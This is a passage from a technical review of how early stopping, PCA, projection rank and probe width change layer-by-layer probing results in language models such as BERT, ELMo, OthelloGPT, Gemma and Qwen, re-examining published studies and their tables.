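PCA reduction and early stopping both favour high-variance directions. Early stopping fits each direction partially, while PCA drops some directions and lets the probe fit the rest in full. In the earlier example with noisy targets, keeping two components would give the layer with two large features an expected error of 0.004, against 0.01 for stopping at step 100. In the layer where feature 1 is small, PCA would almost certainly drop that feature, and the expected error would be about 0.80, against about 0.66 for early stopping.

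Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a language model's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. They used probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. For each of the 42 layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, they joined the activations at three positions in the text into a vector of 10,752 numbers and used PCA to reduce it to 128 components. At layer 22, those components held 52.7 per cent of the variance.

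Jia and Mu had good reason to reduce the dimensions. They used 2,000 examples and five-fold cross-validation, so each probe had only about 1,600 training examples, and training on all 10,752 inputs would have risked overfitting. They also note that the three positions are highly redundant.

PCA kept 52.7 per cent of the variance at layer 22, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the signal it kept. The discarded 47.3 per cent might be mostly irrelevant, or it might include a low-variance direction that predicts the model's behaviour well. The loss of signal could also differ between layers, since 128 components can hold a different share of the variance and of the signal at each depth.

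This matters for the reported peaks. Probes for ignoring the error were most accurate at layer 10 (79.4 per cent), and probes for following it were most accurate at layer 28 (86.2 per cent). Accuracy for ignoring the error was about 80 per cent from layer 10 to layer 25, so a small difference in what PCA discarded could move that peak by many layers. Jia and Mu's four robustness checks varied the cross-validation grouping, text positions, sample size and class balance, but not the number of components. Their main finding, that models follow inserted errors more often on harder tasks, comes from the models' answers and doesn't depend on the probes.

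Keeping a subset of individual neurons, as Alain and Bengio did for Inception v3, is a harsher restriction than keeping the same number of learned directions. Hernandez and Andreas took a ten-dimensional part-of-speech projection of BERT and removed neurons from its input one at a time, starting with those that mattered least. Cutting from 768 neurons to 512 caused no significant loss of accuracy at any layer, but with further cuts, accuracy fell sooner at layers 8 and 12 than at layers 0, 1 and 4. A study that kept 300 neurons per layer would therefore underrate the deeper layers. These neuron counts are upper bounds on how many each layer needs, because greedy removal can miss a better subset.

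### The structural probe and its rank sweep

The structural probe predicts distances in a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "the cat sleeps", "the" depends on "cat" and "cat" depends on "sleeps", so "the" and "sleeps" are two links apart. For words i and j, the predicted distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where B has k rows. Hewitt and Manning trained B to minimise the average absolute difference between this number and the true number of links. They then joined up the words that the probe placed closest together and counted how many of the true links this recovered.

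The probe has no classes, so the K − 1 limit doesn't apply. Matching every distance exactly in a sentence of n words takes n − 1 dimensions, or nine for a ten-word sentence, because each link needs its own perpendicular direction for squared distances to add up along a path. Recovering only the links takes fewer dimensions, because the distances only have to be in roughly the right order.

Hewitt and Manning varied the projection rank k and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. The vectors they probed had 768 dimensions in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large and ELMo, yet all three models seemed to need about the same rank. Hewitt and Manning found this curious and left it for later work.

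They discuss this sweep model by model and don't compare the rank needed at different depths. Their layer profile came from separate probes with no rank limit. The sweep therefore suggests that a limit of 128 would do little harm to these models where they tested it, but not that every layer needs the same number of dimensions. Even a small difference in how the limit affects two layers could change their order. Layer 15 of BERT-large recovered 82.5 per cent of the links and layer 16 recovered 81.7 per cent, so a limit that lowered layer 15's score by one point more than layer 16's would swap them.

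*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) trained a structural probe with the same rank limit, k = 256, at every layer of 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and selected the best layer of each. That limit may well be high enough, since it is twice the largest value that helped in Hewitt and Manning's sweep. But their result came from BERT and ELMo, and it may not carry over to the largest of the 32 models, whose activation vectors have several thousand numbers.

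Agarwal and colleagues also trained a variant of the probe that keeps every dimension. To save computation, they trained it only at the layer where the 256-dimensional probe had done best, so it can't show whether the 256-dimension limit affected which layer did best.

A structural probe's average score can also hide large differences between parts of the target, as in the four-part example. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of three models. The probes recovered links between nearby words much better than links between distant ones. In simple test sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the easy links need fewer dimensions than the hard ones, a low k would favour layers that represent only the easy ones. This is a conjecture,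 because the study did not vary k or the layer.

### Cutting a probe down after training

Researchers can also reduce a probe's rank after training it. Lee and colleagues did this with probes on OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. For each of the 64 squares, a linear probe predicted whether the square was empty, held a piece belonging to the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. This gave 192 weight vectors, three per square, and the probes were 99 per cent accurate.

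Lee and colleagues stacked the weight vectors into one matrix and used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength. Keeping the 80 strongest directions gave 85 per cent accuracy, and keeping 120 gave 99 per cent. The 64 three-way classifiers can use at most two directions each, or 128 in total. Rank 120 therefore restricts them very little, whereas rank 80 removes more than a third of the directions they could be using.

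Lee and colleagues did not retrain the probe at rank 80, so 85 per cent is not the best that a rank-80 probe could do. Singular value decomposition finds the rank-80 matrix closest to the original weights, but a probe's predictions depend on the weights multiplied by the activations. A direction with small weights can strongly affect the predictions if the activations vary a lot along it. For least squares, the best probe of rank r comes from keeping the r strongest directions of the original probe's fitted values, which can differ from the strongest directions of its weights.

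Lee and colleagues' own tensor-product probe supports this interpretation. It learns a vector for each square and a vector for each of the three states, then combines them to make a prediction. In the version they studied most, the square vectors have 52 numbers and the state vectors have 2, so the probe is a linear map of rank at most 52 × 2 = 104. It reached near-perfect accuracy. They compared it with the rank-80 truncation because the two have about the same number of parameters, and concluded that the tensor-product probe had found structure beyond low rank. But that probe could use up to 24 more directions, and it also had the benefit of being trained under its restriction.

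Truncating weights at every layer would introduce a bias opposite to that of PCA. If a layer doubles the size of a useful feature, its fitted weight halves, so truncation becomes more likely to drop the feature while PCA becomes more likely to keep it. Two studies could both report rank-80 probes and favour different layers only because one truncated weights and the other used PCA.

### Why the smallest adequate rank is only an estimate

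One response to all this is to measure how many dimensions each layer needs. Hernandez and Andreas looked for the smallest d for which

S(full) − S(d) ≤ α

where S(full) is the best accuracy from the full activations, S(d) is the accuracy with a d-dimensional projection and α is a tolerance, which they set at 0.05. They did this for parts of speech, for the type of link between two words (dependency labels) and for which word another depends on (dependency edges). The table shows their results for BERT, as dimensions needed with accuracy in brackets.

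| BERT layer | Parts of speech | Dependency labels | Dependency edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (0.81) | 6 (0.83) | 13 (0.60) |
| 1 | 5 (0.84) | 6 (0.88) | 17 (0.71) |
| 4 | 6 (0.88) | 5 (0.90) | 13 (0.77) |
| 8 | 7 (0.88) | 5 (0.90) | 13 (0.81) |
| 12 | 10 (0.85) | 6 (0.88) | 20 (0.76) |

For parts of speech, the number of dimensions rises steadily with depth, and Hernandez and Andreas conclude that deeper layers spread information over more dimensions. The other two tasks support this less strongly. The number for dependency labels stays at 5 or 6 across layers, and the number for edges rises, falls and rises again.

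The tolerance is relative to each layer's own best accuracy, so layer 8 has to reach a higher accuracy than layer 0 to count as adequate. With four dimensions, layer 8 misses its target but could still be more accurate than layer 0 on parts of speech. Concluding that a limit of four dimensions favours layer 0 would therefore require comparing the two layers' accuracies at that rank.

The tolerance α also affects which layers appear to differ. In the four-part example, layer A appears more compact than layer B at a tolerance of 0.05. Its smallest adequate rank is 2, because 0.45 is within 0.05 of its maximum of 0.50, while layer B's is 4. At a tolerance of 0.02, both layers need rank 4, so they appear equally compact.

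More training data can raise the estimate. Suppose the activations have 100 features and the probe fits each part of the target by least squares. If the features follow a normal distribution and a layer can explain a proportion ρ of a part, estimating the weights from n examples adds an expected error of

(1 − ρ) × 100 / (n − 101)

With 500 examples, the added error is 0.23 for each weak part of layer A, more than the 0.1 that the part could contribute. Going from rank 2 to rank 4 would therefore lower R² on new data from 0.44 to 0.37, and the layer would seem to need only two directions. With 5,000 examples, the added error is 0.02, and rank 4 raises R² from 0.45 to 0.49. Noisier labels have the same effect as less data because they lower ρ. Layers with many weak signals are the most sensitive to this effect, so the amount of data can change their apparent rank without changing that of other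 layers.

Random variation in the scores can make the estimate too small if a low rank happens to score well, or too large if a high rank happens to score well and raises the maximum. Hernandez and Andreas trained one probe per setting because preliminary runs showed that random restarts changed d relatively little. But restarting a probe on the same data doesn't show how much d would change with a different sample of sentences. They also tried every rank up to 32 but only 64, 128 and so on above that, so a reported 256 could mean any value from 129 to 256.

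The probe's other settings matter too. When Hernandez and Andreas replaced the nonlinear probe with a linear one at the same ranks, accuracy was generally a little lower, so a linear probe might need more dimensions to meet the same tolerance. They also used a patience of four epochs, so training could stop before a slow-learning projection reached its best score, making its rank look too low.

Rank limits also affect control tasks, by different amounts at different layers. The part-of-speech control task needed 26 dimensions at BERT's layer 0 and 256 at layer 12. Limiting every probe to 10 dimensions would therefore reduce control accuracy at both layers while leaving the real task nearly intact. This would raise selectivity, but the gain could differ between the two layers. For dependency edges, the control task needed only 7 to 12 dimensions, fewer than the real task at every layer of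 BERT, so a low limit would not stop a probe from memorising.

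## How much do stopping and rank change a probe on a single layer?

The worked examples show that stopping and rank can change a probe's score, but not by how much in practice. Two studies, one on ELMo and one on a multilingual version of BERT, varied both settings widely while keeping the activations the same. On ELMo, narrowing a probe barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech but greatly reduced how much it could memorise. The studies' results on early stopping conflict, perhaps because each training step covered far more text in one than in the other.

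### A sweep on ELMo's first layer

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo's first layer, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of hand-annotated text. For part-of-speech tagging, they compared a linear probe with nonlinear probes that had one or two hidden layers. They also trained probes to predict which word each word depends on. The simplest of these was bilinear. For each word i, it chose the word j in the sentence with the highest score hⱼᵀAhᵢ.

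By default, the probes had a rank limit or hidden width of 1,000, and training ran for up to 100,000 steps, about 40 epochs. Hewitt and Liang then varied five settings:

- Rank or hidden width: 2, 4, 10 or 45 for parts of speech, and 5, 10, 50 or 100 for dependencies.
- Maximum steps: 1,500, 3,000, 6,000, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000.
- Training sentences: 400 or 4,000 instead of all 39,832.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights: 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 instead of none.
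- Dropout, which sets a random fraction of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 instead of none.

They judged each probe by its accuracy and by its selectivity, which is that accuracy minus its accuracy on random labels. For dependencies, they made the random labels by attaching each distinct word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, with the same choice everywhere the word appeared. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with selectivity in brackets.

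| Task and probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.1 (29.8) | 97.0 (33.0) |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.5 (4.1) | 97.2 (16.6) |
| Parts of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 (4.2) | 97.4 (3.4) | 97.2 (15.4) |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 (6.6) | 90.4 (16.7) | 91.0 (7.9) |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 (−0.7) | 93.8 (0.7) | 90.5 (6.2) |
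| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 (1.9) | 94.7 (1.3) | 92.8 (3.0) |

### Narrow probes memorise less

On parts of speech, the default probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate as the linear probe. But it also got 92.8 per cent of the random tags right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Narrowing its hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6, because accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent on random tags but only to 97.2 per cent on real tags. Measuring only accuracy on real tags would have shown almost no effect of width.

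Hewitt and Liang chose the settings in the last column by hand and reported scores on their development set, so those scores may be slightly optimistic. This bias is unlikely to explain a drop in memorisation as large as 12 points.

Their paper is inconsistent about the settings they chose. The main text gives a rank of 10 for the linear part-of-speech probe and 45 for the nonlinear ones, while the table's caption gives 10 for all three. Ten is more likely to be correct, because another passage recommends ten hidden units for this task. For the dependency probe with two hidden layers, the text gives a weight decay of 0.1, while the caption gives a rank of 50.

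The text also wrongly lists the default bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7, which is the table's value with dropout. The table's default value is 6.6, so the default bilinear probe is 7.3 points more selective than the default probe with one hidden layer, not 17.4. The default bilinear probe's accuracy is 89.0 per cent in one table and 89.7 in another, for the same layer and nominally the same settings. If this difference comes from retraining, effects of less than a point on this task may be noise.

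Zhu and Rudzicz tested more than 10,000 probe configurations on multilingual BERT, using part-of-speech tags in English, French and Spanish. Smaller probes generally did better, but without weight decay, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than probes with no hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang's most selective part-of-speech probe was linear, so the best width may depend on the activations as well as the task.

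Wide probes can also score well on newer language models without learning the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests a probe with 1,024 hidden units on six models, using a task about the colours of objects. In a Llama base model, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4 per cent of the time with real labels and 88.2 per cent with control labels. In all six models, the probe scored at least as well with control labels as with real ones. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe could do well on this measure by always listing the common ones.

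### How many steps are enough?

Hewitt and Liang found that early stopping had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity but raised selectivity for the nonlinear dependency probes. They still list early stopping among the methods that failed, because no step limit produced both high accuracy and high selectivity.

Some of their step limits may never have taken effect. By default, they halved the learning rate after each epoch without a new lowest development loss and stopped training after four such epochs in a row. A probe that met this condition after 15 epochs would have stopped at about 37,500 steps, whether the limit was 50,000 or 100,000.

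Even the lowest limit, 1,500 steps, covered 0.6 of an epoch, or about 24,000 sentences. That is six times as many as in the runs limited to 4,000 training sentences, and training on fewer sentences did raise part-of-speech selectivity. A probe can't memorise the random tag of a word it has never seen, so removing sentences limits memorisation in a way that the 1,500-step limit largely doesn't.

Zhu and Rudzicz, by contrast, found that stopping before 24,000 steps could reduce probe quality, and that training for longer than that brought no considerable improvement. They tried limits of 1,500, 3,000, 6,000, 12,000, 24,000 and 96,000 steps, as well as no limit. Because they tested nothing between 12,000 and 24,000, training could have become long enough anywhere in that range.

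The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain this:

- Data per step: 24,000 steps were about 4 epochs for Zhu and Rudzicz, whose English training set had 177,000 words. If the 4 epochs refer to English, that is roughly 700,000 words of training. Hewitt and Liang's shortest run covered nearly as much text, about 570,000 words at a typical 24 words per sentence, in a sixteenth of the steps.
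- Learning rate: Zhu and Rudzicz tried rates from 0.000003 to 0.0001. Hewitt and Liang don't state their starting rate, but they used Adam, whose usual default is 0.001. At that rate, a weight can move by about 1.5 in 1,500 steps, while at 0.0001 it needs about 15,000 steps to move as far.
- Activations: ELMo and multilingual BERT may distribute their variance differently across directions, which changes how quickly a probe learns.
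- Outcome: Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy and selectivity. Zhu and Rudzicz also measured cross-entropy, which can keep improving after the predicted tags have stopped changing. Selectivity can also hide an effect of stopping if accuracy falls equally on real and random labels.

The first two differences could be a sufficient explanation on their own. Hewitt and Liang's shortest runs may have trained on about as many words, and moved the probes' weights about as far, as Zhu and Rudzicz's runs had when further training stopped helping. Neither study tests this explanation, since neither used the other's activations or data.

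Epoch counts are no easier to compare across studies than step counts. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained one kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 200 epochs without early stopping. Each epoch was a single update on the full training set, so the probe trained for only 200 steps, compared with 24,000 steps in Zhu and Rudzicz's 4 epochs. Bajwa and Poesio did not vary the length of training.

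Few studies of current language models vary how long they train their probes. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the shortest path between nodes in a small tree and trained probes to predict how many links separated two nodes. They tried 500, 1,000 and 1,500 training steps, combined with learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, but they tabulate their results by projection rank and not by number of steps. Their default settings, 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, are the highest values they tried, so the sweep can't show whether training for longer would have helped.

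In medical imaging, *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (2025) reports that probe accuracy generally did not improve after 20 epochs. The paper cautions that the learning rate and optimiser could change this, and reports finding no literature on how many epochs a probe needs.

### Different scores favour different settings

The best setting can also depend on how a study scores its probes. Zhu and Rudzicz compared selectivity with a measure that Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2020. Selectivity randomises the labels, while Pimentel's measure randomises the activations instead and records how much the probe's cross-entropy rises.

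Zhu and Rudzicz ranked their configurations by both measures and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, so the measures agree only weakly. The correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single measure are also low, between 0.06 and 0.18. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless say that the two measures "highly agree", because the two sets of correlations are similar.

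The low values may partly reflect near-ties. If thousands of configurations perform almost equally well, much of their order is due to chance, even when both measures agree on which configurations are clearly bad. This would fit with Zhu and Rudzicz's finding that both measures support the same general advice to train for long enough, use a small weight decay and avoid very large probes. But a researcher who picked the best configuration by accuracy could easily end up with a different probe from one who picked by cross-entropy.

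### Rank and PCA on newer models

Dawes and colleagues limited the probe's rank in two steps. They used PCA to reduce each layer's activations to ten components, then trained a projection to 2, 3, 4 or 5 dimensions. The table shows the lowest mean squared error at any layer for the 2- and 5-dimensional projections. The R1-distilled models are reasoning models, which write out their working before answering.

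| Model | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 1.8B | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 7B | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 14B | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The largest improvements were about 7 per cent, in the two bigger chat models, and one reasoning model did slightly worse with more dimensions. The number of PCA components had a clearer effect. In the 14B reasoning model, going from 10 to 50 components substantially improved the correlation between predicted and true distances, although ten components already held about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. The remaining tenth therefore contained useful signal.

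Dawes and colleagues kept ten components anyway. When they removed a probe's directions from the model's activations, the model's output probabilities changed much less if the probe had used 50 components instead of ten. They concluded that the additional directions help a probe predict distance but matter less to how the model solves the task. That is a good reason to set a low limit when looking for directions the model uses, but not when measuring how much information a layer holds.

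PCA also discarded signal in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a study of a small network trained on nested brackets. At layer 2, a probe on the first ten components had an R² of 0.08 for nesting depth, worse than a ridge probe on all the dimensions. The choice of probe changed the score on familiar sequences, but no setting in a sweep of 8, 16 or 32 components and four ridge penalties gave a positive R² on sequences longer or deeper than those in training.

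For other properties, a PCA limit makes little difference. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares probes on 100 components with probes on the full activations. For one of its two methods, the scores differed by at most 0.006. For the other, removing PCA in an ablation changed the scores by 0.012 to 0.031, which is small but could matter if two layers had similar scores.

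*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a sweep from 4 to 64 components in which the best accuracy at any layer varied by no more than five percentage points for each property. The paper reasonably concludes that the choice of 16 components did not produce its main results. However, neighbouring layers differ by less than five points in many profiles.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the 256-dimensional structural probe and its full-dimensional variant had strongly correlated average accuracies across models on a set of grammar tests. They suggest that the extra dimensions are not critical, but we can't tell from a correlation whether the larger probe was better by a similar amount in every model.

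### What one layer cannot show

A setting-by-layer interaction depends on how much a new probe setting changes the score at each of two layers, and a sweep on one layer measures only one of those changes. A large change at one layer may leave the comparison intact if the other layer changes equally, and a small change doesn't rule out a larger one at the other layer. Hewitt and Liang lost only 0.1 points of part-of-speech accuracy by narrowing the one-hidden-layer probe on ELMo's first layer, but they trained only default probes on the second. With default settings the first layer led by 0.3 points, so a half-point change at the second layer could either reverse that lead or more than double it.

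Dawes and colleagues report only the best score across layers in their rank comparison. This doesn't reveal an interaction either, because the best score can stay the same while the layer it comes from changes.

The same training settings can affect probes differently at different layers. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) trained probes on language models that read medical records, using a learning rate of 0.0001, a patience of 10 epochs and a limit of 50 epochs at every layer. Because the settings were the same, it attributes any differences to the representations "rather than probe tuning". It also tested sensitivity at layer 32 of one model, with three learning rates and three random seeds. But 50 epochs may be enough at layer 32 and too few at layer 8, and all nine probes in the sensitivity test could still agree.

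## When have probe choices changed the conclusion about where knowledge sits?

Most known reversals of the conclusion come from changing how a study scores or combines layers, not from changing when probe training stops or how many dimensions the probes use. The closest evidence on stopping is from BERT, where the layers a probe relied on most shifted during training and differed between random seeds. For rank, the closest evidence is a study that tried four projection sizes but didn't report whether the best layer changed.

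### Training time and random seeds on BERT

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, trained a single probe on all 12 layers of BERT Base and recorded which layers it relied on. The probe, GridLoc, works in two stages. At each layer, a small recurrent network gives every token in the sentence a weight, and GridLoc uses these weights to average the token vectors into one sentence vector, v(ℓ). It then gives each layer a weight

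a(ℓ) = exp(w·v(ℓ)) / Σ exp(w·v(k))

where the sum runs over all the layers k and w is a vector that GridLoc learns. A classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average of the 12 sentence vectors. The layer weights depend on the sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues learned one set of weights for all sentences.

Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on ten sentence-classification tasks, using 20 random seeds per task and recording the probe's state over 30 epochs. They varied training time and seed, but not rank. Their experiment also differs from stopping a separate probe at each layer, because GridLoc is a single probe that divides weight among all the layers.

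Niu and colleagues plot the layer weights over time for one run. The task was to detect whether someone had replaced a noun or verb in the sentence, and the average weights didn't settle until about epoch 15. They don't quantify the shift or report when the weights settled on the other tasks, so this example doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

On another task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the probe reached its best validation score at epoch 7 with one seed and epoch 8 with another. If the layer weights on this task also take about 15 epochs to settle, early stopping at the best validation score would record them only about halfway to settling. Accuracy can level off before the weights do when several layers contain the same information, because moving weight between those layers hardly changes the predictions.

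The two seeds also produced different layer weights. For each test sentence, Niu and colleagues recorded the layer with the highest weight. The standard deviation of that layer number was 2.16 with the first seed and 0.78 with the second. The last layer had the highest weight for a noticeable group of sentences with the first seed, but not with the second. Two researchers using the same settings but different seeds could therefore disagree about whether BERT's last layer matters for word order.

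The preferred layer varied between sentences on every task. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree to 2.36 for tense. According to the text, it was at least one layer on all but two tasks, but the table lists four tasks below one layer.

### Testing the pipeline claim

Niu and colleagues also tested whether BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline. They began with a 2019 study by Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah, who had trained separate probes on each layer for the same ten tasks. Jawahar and colleagues concluded that surface information is in BERT's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

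The table lists the peak layer for each task. The last column shows a second assignment by Niu and colleagues, which gives each task a different layer and maximizes the product of the accuracies.

| Task | Level | Peak layer | Layer when no two tasks share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 3 |
| Word content | Surface | 4 | 4 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 6 | 6 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 8 |
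| Swapped words | Syntactic | 9 | 11 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 5 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 6 | 9 |
| Object number | Semantic | 7 | 7 |
| Replaced word | Semantic | 12 | 12 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 9 | 10 |

To measure agreement with the pipeline, they used Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two orders are unrelated and approaches 1 as they agree. It compares tasks in pairs:

τ = (C − D) / √((P − G)(P − L))

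C is the number of pairs in the predicted order, and D is the number in reverse order. P is the total number of pairs, G is the number from the same level, and L is the number that share a layer.

For all ten tasks, the peak layers give a τ of 0.60. Without the two surface tasks, τ drops to 0.27. Of the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in 8, earlier in 3, and at the same layer in 4, so τ = (8 − 3)/√(15 × 23) = 0.27. When every task has its own layer, 8 pairs are in the predicted order and 7 are reversed, and τ is 0.05. The surface tasks clearly come first, but the evidence for syntax before semantics is weak.

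Tense moves from layer 9 to layer 5 between the two columns, probably because its accuracy is almost flat across layers, differing by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. A probe setting that raised accuracy at one of these layers by half a point more than at another could therefore reverse their order.

The result also depends on which tasks count as semantic. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and the two number tasks are arguably syntactic. Moving those three to the syntactic group leaves only two semantic tasks and raises τ to 0.60. Of the 12 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, 10 then peak in the predicted order, 2 tie and none are reversed. Two semantic tasks are too few to establish a pipeline, but the weak correlation under the original grouping could come from how the tasks were labeled as well as from BERT.

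GridLoc gave a similar result. Niu and colleagues took the top layer from each of the 20 seeds at each of the 30 epochs, which gave 600 values per task. The correlation with the pipeline was τ = 0.50 for all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface tasks. They consider this result more robust because it uses more values. But the 30 epochs of one run are not independent, so the evidence is closer to 20 independent values than to 600. Pooling also counts early epochs, when the layer weights may still be changing, as heavily as later ones. Calculating τ separately for each epoch would show whether the pipeline order becomes clearer or weaker as training continues.

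Niu and colleagues then re-examined the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues had reported for BERT-large. The learned layer weights and the gains from adding layers gave different answers:

- The centre of gravity of the learned weights correlated only weakly with the pipeline order (r = 0.32, p = 0.44).
- The average layer number weighted by gains, which Tenney and colleagues call the expected layer, correlated strongly with it (r = 0.93, p = 0.0005).

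The strong correlation has another possible explanation. A task that gains equally from each of the 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, the average of 1 through 24, while a task that gains mostly from the first few layers has a much lower one. A task can therefore appear later in the pipeline just because its gains are more evenly spread. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains were from an even spread and found that this also correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = −0.87, p = 0.005). They also note that the largest gain fell within the first four layers for all eight tasks and at the first layer for six. With only eight tasks, we can't tell from these correlations whether the later tasks use deeper layers or simply more layers, and Niu and colleagues call the pipeline claim inconclusive at best.

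The gains also depend on how the probes were trained. Each probe in the series could give its extra layer a weight near zero, so adding a layer should not lower the score of a perfectly fitted probe. Yet Niu and colleagues note that scores often fell substantially. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the new layers contained distracting features that led the probe to overfit. If so, the measured gains depend partly on how much the probe overfits to each new layer, and a different stopping rule or penalty could change a task's estimated depth.

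*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a milder result from a Dutch BERT model and multilingual BERT. Both models roughly followed the classic order of tasks, but information about parts of speech was spread across more layers than the peak suggested. The most informative layers came earlier in multilingual BERT than in single-language models.

GridLoc's results on tree depth suggest that a single layer number may be too coarse a summary. On this task, GridLoc gave prepositions their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. For the other nine tasks, it usually focused on the same word at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. To predict tense, for example, it focused on the verb or its ending. Niu and colleagues found these word positions more stable than the layer weights.

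### Projection size

Dawes and colleagues trained their tree-distance probes with 2, 3, 4 or 5 dimensions at every layer. For each size they report the lowest error but not the layer it came from, so we can't tell whether the best layer changed with probe size.

The paper reports that probes of every size did best in the middle-to-late layers of the reasoning models, which meant roughly layers 25 to 35 for the 14B model with the 5-dimensional probe. The best layer could still have shifted with probe size, for example from layer 27 to layer 33, since both are in the middle-to-late range.

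Most of the improvement came from the third dimension. In the 7B chat model, the lowest error fell by 5.1 per cent between 2 and 3 dimensions and by another 2.1 per cent between 3 and 5. In the 14B reasoning model, the lowest errors for the four sizes were all within 1.6 per cent of each other.

The 7B reasoning model did 3 per cent worse with 3 dimensions than with 2. A 3-dimensional projection can reproduce any 2-dimensional one by setting its third row to zero, so it is at least as capable. The lost accuracy must therefore come from how the probe was fitted or from chance differences between the training and test examples. Either could also affect comparisons between layers, so a layer whose error is 1 or 2 per cent lower than its neighbour's may not really be better.

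Dawes and colleagues warn that their best scores may be optimistic because they chose the best layer separately for each model and projection size without held-out data. The length of training is also unclear, since the main text describes 1,500 epochs of stochastic gradient descent and the appendix describes 1,500 steps of AdamW. These two procedures could fit low-variance directions to different degrees.

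Hernandez and Andreas's rank estimates for five BERT layers are each relative to that layer's own best accuracy, so they don't show whether probing two layers at the same rank would change which one gives higher accuracy.

Measurements of variance show how unequal a common PCA limit can be. Li and Subramani counted the principal components needed to hold 90 per cent of the variance at three depths:

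| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| GPT-2 small | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In GPT-2 small, ten components would keep at least 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layer but less than half in the first layer, which needs 37 components to reach 50 per cent. In BERT Base, ten components would keep less than half of the variance at all three depths.

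Li and Subramani also found that probes for inflection stayed accurate even in strongly compressed middle layers. If one direction holds 90 per cent of the variance, much of what the probe uses may lie in the other 10 per cent. A study that reduced every layer to a few components could therefore underestimate how much information about inflection GPT-2's middle layers hold, even while keeping nearly all their variance. These are measurements of the activations, so we can't tell from them how much the layer profile would change.

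### Linear and nonlinear probes

Li and Subramani also compared two kinds of probe across the layers of their models: linear regression and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a nonlinear probe with at least one hidden layer. They used the probes to predict each word's inflection and its base form, which they treat as a measure of lexical identity. For "walked", these would be past tense and "walk".

For inflection, the two probes gave similar profiles. The MLP's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.01 to 0.05 higher for two model families and about equal or slightly lower for the Qwen2.5 models.

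For base forms, the MLP was less accurate than linear regression by 0.2 to 0.5. The gap was largest in the early layers, where the linear probe does best, and gradually shrank with depth. The MLP can therefore make lexical identity appear to fade less. Suppose a linear probe's accuracy falls from 0.9 in an early layer to 0.5 in a late one. An MLP that trails it by 0.5 early and 0.2 late would fall only from 0.4 to 0.3. Accuracy would be higher in the early layer for both probes, but by 0.4 for the linear probe and 0.1 for the MLP.

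An MLP with a wide enough hidden layer can reproduce any linear classifier, so the MLP's lower scores must come from its size, its penalty or how it was trained, rather than from the information being linear. The English data contain 7,848 distinct base forms, many of them rare, so training could end before the MLP has learned to separate them. A hidden layer narrower than the activation vector would also limit the MLP's rank. The comparison changed the whole probe at once, so it doesn't separate these explanations.

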